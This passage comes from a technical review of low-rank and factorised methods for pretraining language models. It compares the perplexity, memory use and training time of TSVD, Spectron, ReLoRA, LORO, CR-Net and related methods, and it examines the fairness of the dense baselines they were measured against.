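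These proportions stayed nearly constant across the four model sizes, so a developer could measure them on a small dense model and apply them to a larger one. They also held between the 7B and 13B versions of Meta's Llama 2, but changed in the 70B version, which has smaller key and value matrices because its attention heads share keys and values.

| Model | One rank for every matrix: rank, perplexity | Rank by energy: queries and keys / values and outputs / feed-forward, perplexity |
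|---|---|---|
| 60M | 128, 14.43 | 88 / 132 / 184, 14.15 |
| 130M | 256, 11.35 | 136 / 204 / 288, 11.30 |
| 350M | 256, 9.12 | 136 / 204 / 288, 9.16 |

The gains are small and reverse at the largest size. Kamali and colleagues attribute the reversal to a spike in the gradient early in training, although the method is meant to keep gradients under control. At 60M, the energy rule also gave most of the block's weights to the feed-forward layers and made the model slightly larger, which may explain its gain there.

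### TSVD's results and their baselines

The main experiments used LLaMA-style models on C4. Every method saw the same amount of text, from 1.1 billion tokens for the smallest model to 13.1 billion for the largest:

| Perplexity (parameters, millions) | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.93 (58) | 12.07 (134) | 9.15 (368) | 7.67 (1,339) |
| Plain factorisation | 14.98 (42) | 11.72 (94) | 9.23 (185) | 7.71 (609) |
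| CoLA | 14.83 (45) | 11.57 (101) | 9.22 (222) | 7.74 (760) |
| TSVD | 14.15 (44) | 11.30 (90) | 9.16 (176) | 7.59 (650) |

TSVD matched or beat the dense model at every size without extra training text, which would be a stronger result than Spectron's if the baselines are sound. They may not be, because plain factorisation also beat dense training at the two smaller sizes and came within 1% of it at the others, whereas Glentis and colleagues had found it at least 10% worse on the same dataset. A factorised model should not beat a well-tuned dense one of the same shape on unseen text, so the small dense models may have been poorly tuned.

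The perplexities are also about half of those in earlier studies with the same model shapes and dataset. Glentis and colleagues' best dense 1B model reached 13.97, while Kamali and colleagues report 7.67 for a dense model of the same shape and credit better starting weights, tokenisation and optimiser settings for the difference. Better training is unlikely to halve perplexity, so the measurement probably changed. For example, a tokeniser that splits text into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict. Comparisons within the table are still fair, but the figures cannot be compared with those of other studies.

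In the table, TSVD improved on plain factorisation by 5.5% at 60M, 3.6% at 130M and less than 2% at the two larger sizes. Keeping the factors perpendicular therefore helped least in the larger models, where low-rank training would save the most.

Nobody has compared TSVD with Spectron directly, and Shivagunde and colleagues tested neither. The TSVD and Spectron papers both tested CoLA, however. Spectron's perplexity was 10% lower than CoLA's for a model cut down from 134 million parameters, and TSVD's was 2% lower at the same size. The datasets and optimisers differed, so this is only a rough indication that Muon-style updates help more than perpendicular factors.

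### Other factorised methods from 2026

Like TSVD, *Spectral Compact Training* (2026), published a month earlier, stores every matrix in three parts and keeps the factors perpendicular. It updates the factors themselves, then uses QR decomposition to make their columns perpendicular again. In its example, a feed-forward matrix in a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model shrinks from 234.9 million weights to 1.18 million at rank 32. That rank is 0.4% of the layer's width, far below the ranks at which LORO and Spectron had already lost much of their quality.

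*ELAS* aims at the remaining arithmetic in low-rank models by setting two of every four activations to zero.

*Riemannian Gradient Descent for Low-Rank Architectures* (2026) applies the idea behind LORO to pairs of attention matrices, treating each pair as a single low-rank matrix. With tuned learning rates, the method did not consistently beat AdamW in small experiments, and the choice of geometry, momentum and normalisation made little difference. The paper suggests that an advantage may appear only in larger models, but LORO and Spectron already showed gains over AdamW at about 100 million parameters.

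## Time, memory and model size compared

Factorised models stay small after training, while adapter methods mainly save memory or time during training. The table compares each method with the largest dense model that its developers or a later study tested it against.

| Method | Dense warm-up, share of run | What trains afterwards | What remains at the end | Largest dense model compared | Quality against that model | Saving |
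|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factorisation | None | Two factors per layer | Factors | 1.3B | Perplexity 30% worse, or 7% worse with rebalancing and resets | 54% less memory for weights and Adam's averages |
| Spectron | None | Factors | Factors | 780M | Same loss at equal compute | 42% fewer weights, but 19% more time |
| TSVD | None | Factors with perpendicular columns | Factors | 1.3B | Perplexity 1% better | 51% fewer weights |
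| InRank-Efficient | None in feed-forward layers | Feed-forward factors, dense attention | Feed-forward factors, dense attention | 774M | Perplexity 2% better, on repeated text | 38% less time, 43% fewer weights |
| Cuttlefish | 14% to 32% | Factors | Factors | 345M | Loss of 1.60 against 1.58 | 28% fewer weights |
| PreLoRA | About half | Adapters of rank 8 to 64 | Dense model | 300M | Accuracy roughly kept, training loss higher | A third less time |
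| ReLoRA | A quarter to a third | A series of adapters | Dense model | 1.3B | Perplexity 3% worse | 8% less time on eight A100 GPUs |
| ReLoRA, no dense warm-up | None | A series of adapters | Dense model | 1.3B | Perplexity 18% worse, and 54% worse at 350M | 32% less memory for weights, gradients and averages |
| Self-guided training | Dense weights beside the factors for half the run | Feed-forward factors | Feed-forward factors | 1.3B | Perplexity 3% worse at equal compute | 42% fewer weights |

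Readers can't use the quality column to rank the methods, because no study ran all of them and their baselines differ. For example, the dense baselines for InRank and TSVD were probably weak, and Spectron needed 72% more text to reach its result.

### How a dense warm-up limits the time saved

A dense warm-up runs at the speed of ordinary training, so any saving has to come from the rest of the run. If a method spends a share f of its steps on dense training and then runs s times as fast, its total time is

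T / T_dense = f + (1 − f) / s.

If a fraction f of the training steps are dense warm-up, the whole run takes at least a fraction f of the time needed for fully dense training. With a dense warm-up of one third, a run can be at most three times as fast as dense training, even if the later steps take no time.

Lialin and colleagues measured how many training examples ReLoRA and dense training processed per second on three sets of Nvidia GPUs. The table applies the formula to their measurements with f = 1/3:

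| GPUs | Dense, examples per second | ReLoRA after the switch | s | T / T_dense | Faster by, from the formula | Faster by, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A100 | 137 | 157 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 9% | 9% |
| 6 A6000 Ada | 84 | 124 | 1.48 | 0.78 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 RTX 3090 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 2.02 | 0.66 | 51% | 51% |

On the A6000 GPUs, ReLoRA takes 1/3 + (2/3) × (84/124) = 0.785 of the dense training time, which makes the run 27% faster. This matches the times Lialin and colleagues report, 152 hours for dense training and 119 hours for ReLoRA. The published 32% appears to come from averaging the two speeds, since (84 + 2 × 124) / 3 is about 111 examples per second, the figure they list for the whole run. That average gives too little weight to the dense phase, which covers a third of the examples but takes 42% of the time.

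The formula also fits the full run on eight A100 GPUs. Dense training of the 1.3B model took 93.5 hours and ReLoRA took 86, close to the predicted 85.6. Part of the speedup came from fitting twice as many examples on each GPU at once. Lialin and colleagues report that ReLoRA took 440 GPU-hours and saved 56, but 86 hours on eight GPUs is 688 GPU-hours, so those figures probably cover only the adapter phase.

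The time saved by skipping the dense warm-up depends on s. On the A100 GPUs, ReLoRA's time would fall only from 92% to 87% of the dense time, which would do little to make up for the loss of quality. On the RTX 3090 GPUs, it would fall from 66% to 49%.

The formula also gives s for a finished run. Cuttlefish trained WideResNet-50 densely for 24% of its epochs and finished in 76% of the dense time, so its factorised epochs ran about 1.45 times as fast as dense ones. The factorised model had 54% of the dense model's weights.

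All of this assumes that both runs have the same number of steps. Extra steps increase the time proportionally. Spectron's 454M model had no dense warm-up, and its steps ran 1.44 times as fast as those of the 780M dense model. But it trained for 1.72 times as many steps, so training took 19% longer (1.72 / 1.44 ≈ 1.19).

### Peak memory

On the 1.3B model, ReLoRA reduced memory use per GPU from 27.8 GB to 22.3 GB at the same batch size per GPU, a saving of 5.5 GB. At two bytes per number, the expected saving is about 6 GB. The 1.3 billion dense weights take 10.4 GB with their gradients and Adam's averages. After the switch, the frozen weights and the adapters take 2.8 GB, and the gradients and averages of the 250 million trainable weights take 1.5 GB. The other 17 or 18 GB hardly changes, and most of it probably holds intermediate results used in the backward pass.

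The run still needs 27.8 GB at its peak because it starts with a dense warm-up. A GPU with 24 GB could hold the adapter phase but not the warm-up, unless the developer used smaller batches. PreLoRA's joint phase and self-guided training need even more memory at their peaks than dense training.

A developer can avoid this limit by running the dense warm-up on other machines. ReLoRA starts from an ordinary checkpoint, so the first third of a run could use a few large rented GPUs and the rest could use smaller ones. Lialin and colleagues started their 1.3B runs from dense checkpoints saved at 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. A developer can therefore reuse one dense run for several experiments.

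Adapters save less memory than factorised layers even after the switch. Glentis and colleagues calculated the memory for weights and Adam's averages. Kong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Net*, also counted gradients. Their own design, CR-Net, makes each layer's output a low-rank correction to the output of the matching matrix one layer earlier. For a model with 1,339 million dense weights and a rank of 512, a quarter of the width, the savings are:

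| Method | Saving without gradients | Saving with gradients | Weights in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 21% | 32% | 1,339M |
| GaLore | 41% | 34% | 1,339M |
| Factorised layers | 54% | 55% | 609M |

GaLore's memory advantage shrinks when gradients are counted, because it computes them in full before compressing them. When gradients are left out, an adapter can need more memory than dense training. At 130 million parameters and a rank of a third of the width, Glentis and colleagues give 0.84 GB for the adapter model and 0.81 GB for the dense one, but the adapter model uses less memory once gradients are included.

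Neither count includes the intermediate results, which can take up more memory than everything else. Kong and colleagues estimate that these results take 71 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model that processes 16 sequences of 256 tokens at once. The model's weights, gradients and averages take about 56 GB. Training can store fewer intermediate results and recompute the rest, which takes more time. With their recomputation schemes, the estimate falls to 25 GB for CoLA and 23 GB for CR-Net, compared with 51 GB for a dense model with standard recomputation. A method that halves the memory for weights may therefore reduce total GPU memory by much less than half, depending on the batch.

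### The size of the finished model

ReLoRA and PreLoRA merge their adapters into dense matrices, so the finished model takes as much time and memory to run as an ordinary dense model. Merging does let the model run on standard software without changes.

A smaller model isn't proportionally faster, though. Kong and colleagues timed the 1B models on an A100 GPU. The dense model processed 79,581 tokens per second. The model factorised by LORO has 55% fewer weights but processed 85,449, only 7% more. CR-Net was 46% faster than the dense model. Wei and colleagues found that their 464M model, which has factorised feed-forward layers and narrower attention, was 17% faster than a 729M dense model that already used the faster grouped-query attention.

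The memory saving is more dependable. A factorised model with 609 million weights takes 1.2 GB at two bytes per weight, and its dense counterpart takes 2.7 GB. The saving matters most when the model has to fit on a small device, or when one machine has to hold several models.

### Why fewer operations may not save time

ReLoRA's speed depends on more than the number of multiplications. In a layer of the 1.3B model, a rank-128 adapter and its frozen matrix need about 23% fewer multiplications than a dense layer, counting three passes per dense matrix. That would make training at most 1.31 times as fast. Lialin and colleagues measured speedups of 1.15 times on A100 GPUs, 1.48 on A6000s and 2.02 on RTX 3090s. Assuming all three tests used a model of this design, the A100 speedup is below this limit and the other two are above it.

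Lialin and colleagues attribute the difference to the speed of the GPUs' memory. Dense training reads and writes gradients and optimizer averages for every weight at every step, which takes longer on hardware with slow memory. ReLoRA also sends fewer gradients between GPUs. Its largest time savings therefore came on the cheaper machines.

At the higher rank of 512, the same layer needs about 6% more multiplications than a dense one. Kong and colleagues quote speeds from the CoLA paper for a 1B model on one A100 GPU. ReLoRA processed 6,942 tokens per second and dense training 7,161. On the same type of GPU, CoLA reached 11,506 and CR-Net 13,422. CR-Net does 63% less arithmetic per step than the dense model, which would allow 2.7 times the speed, but it ran only 1.9 times as fast.

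One reason is that factorising a layer lowers its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations for each byte of data that the processor has to move. Wang and colleagues used this idea to explain why factorising the early layers of a convolutional network saves little time. A similar count works for a linear layer. If T tokens pass through an m × n matrix, the processor does Tmn multiplications and moves about mn + T(m + n) numbers. For a large batch, the ratio approaches

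mn / (m + n).

With large batches, multiplying by a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix takes about 1,024 multiply-adds for each number read or written, while multiplying by a 2,048 × 512 factor takes about 410. The factors need less arithmetic in total, but the processor spends more of its time waiting for data. The ratio is even lower for small batches, so Wang and colleagues timed their small image networks with batches of 1,024.

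Parts of the model that stay dense also limit the gain. Wei and colleagues reduced the feed-forward layers of a 1.3B model to 32% of their weights, and training ran 1.35 times as fast. They found that these layers account for 54% of the model's running time. If the share is the same in training, the time formula with 0.46 in place of f implies that the feed-forward layers became about 1.9 times as fast, while the cut in weights would suggest 3.1 times.

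Operation counts can also overstate how much a method slows training. Janson and colleagues put the extra arithmetic of self-guided training at about 25%, but it took only 6.5% longer than plain factorisation at 454 million parameters, and 21% longer at 94 million.

### How the baseline decides the result

The same low-rank model can look better or worse than dense training, depending on what the comparison keeps equal. The table gives one published result for each choice, and two for the optimiser:

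| What is equal | Low-rank model | Dense model | Perplexity, low-rank / dense | Result for low rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | ReLoRA, 1.3B | 1.3B | 17.27 / 16.83 | 3% worse |
| Trainable weights | ReLoRA, 1.3B | 250M | 17.27 / 21.73 | 21% better |
| Total weights | LORO, 185M | 185M | 18.84 / 21.40 | 12% better |
| Compute | Factorised, 464M | 729M | 14.27 / 14.29 | Level |
| Text, dense model with plain Adam | Factorised with resets, 609M | 1,339M | 15.01 / 16.52 | 9% better |
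| Text, dense model with Stable-SPAM | Factorised with resets, 609M | 1,339M | 15.01 / 13.97 | 7% worse |

If both models train for the same number of steps, they train on the same text. This comparison suits a developer with limited text, but it favours the dense model if that model does more arithmetic per token. Comparing models with the same number of trainable weights is the least informative, because ReLoRA also uses a frozen matrix that the smaller dense model lacks.

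Comparing models with equal total weights suits a developer who cares about how much compute the finished model needs to run. The LORO comparison is fairly well controlled, because its two models have the same number of weights, and so do about the same arithmetic per token, and were trained on the same text.

An equal-compute comparison suits a developer with plenty of text and a fixed budget of operations. The 464M model matched the dense model's perplexity with 36% fewer weights. But equal operations do not mean equal time, and Spectron's run took longer. In Janson and colleagues' tests, LORO and CoLA, at 94 million parameters, also took 50% and 68% longer than the dense 134M model, which took about as many operations to train as Spectron.

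The ReLoRA results look weaker when dense training gets the same amount of time. In the 86 hours of the ReLoRA run, dense training would have completed about 27,600 of its 30,000 steps, and by step 20,000 the dense model had a lower perplexity than ReLoRA reached at the end. At the speeds measured on the A6000 GPUs, dense training would have completed about 23,500 steps in ReLoRA's time, and at the RTX 3090 speeds about 19,900. By this estimate, dense training would match or beat ReLoRA's perplexity on all three machines, so ReLoRA has an advantage only when there is too little memory for dense training.

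The last two rows of the table differ only in the optimiser for the dense model. Glentis and colleagues argue that dense models have lost to low-rank ones in several papers because the dense models were poorly trained. Stable-SPAM resets Adam's averages, which also helped the factorised model, and the comparison is unfair if only one side gets such improvements. Janson and colleagues took more care than most, training the dense models with Muon and searching over learning rates and weight decays for every configuration.

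Shivagunde and colleagues point out that papers often copy baseline figures from earlier work, and that those figures usually come from a single run. In their 7-billion-parameter comparison, Kong and colleagues took the dense baseline from earlier papers. That model, trained using Adam with its averages stored in eight bits, had a perplexity of 15.47, while CR-Net reached 13.72. Apollo, an optimiser that keeps the weights dense but compresses Adam's averages, reached 14.39, so a better optimiser alone removed more than half of CR-Net's lead.

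At 13 billion parameters, Kong and colleagues appear to have trained the dense baseline themselves. After 40,000 steps, it had a perplexity of 17.85 and CR-Net had 18.12. At the same step in the 7-billion-parameter comparison, CR-Net had the lower perplexity, 16.01 against 18.09. The two comparisons differ in both model size and baseline, so they do not establish why the results changed, but a weak copied baseline could account for much of CR-Net's lead at 7 billion parameters.
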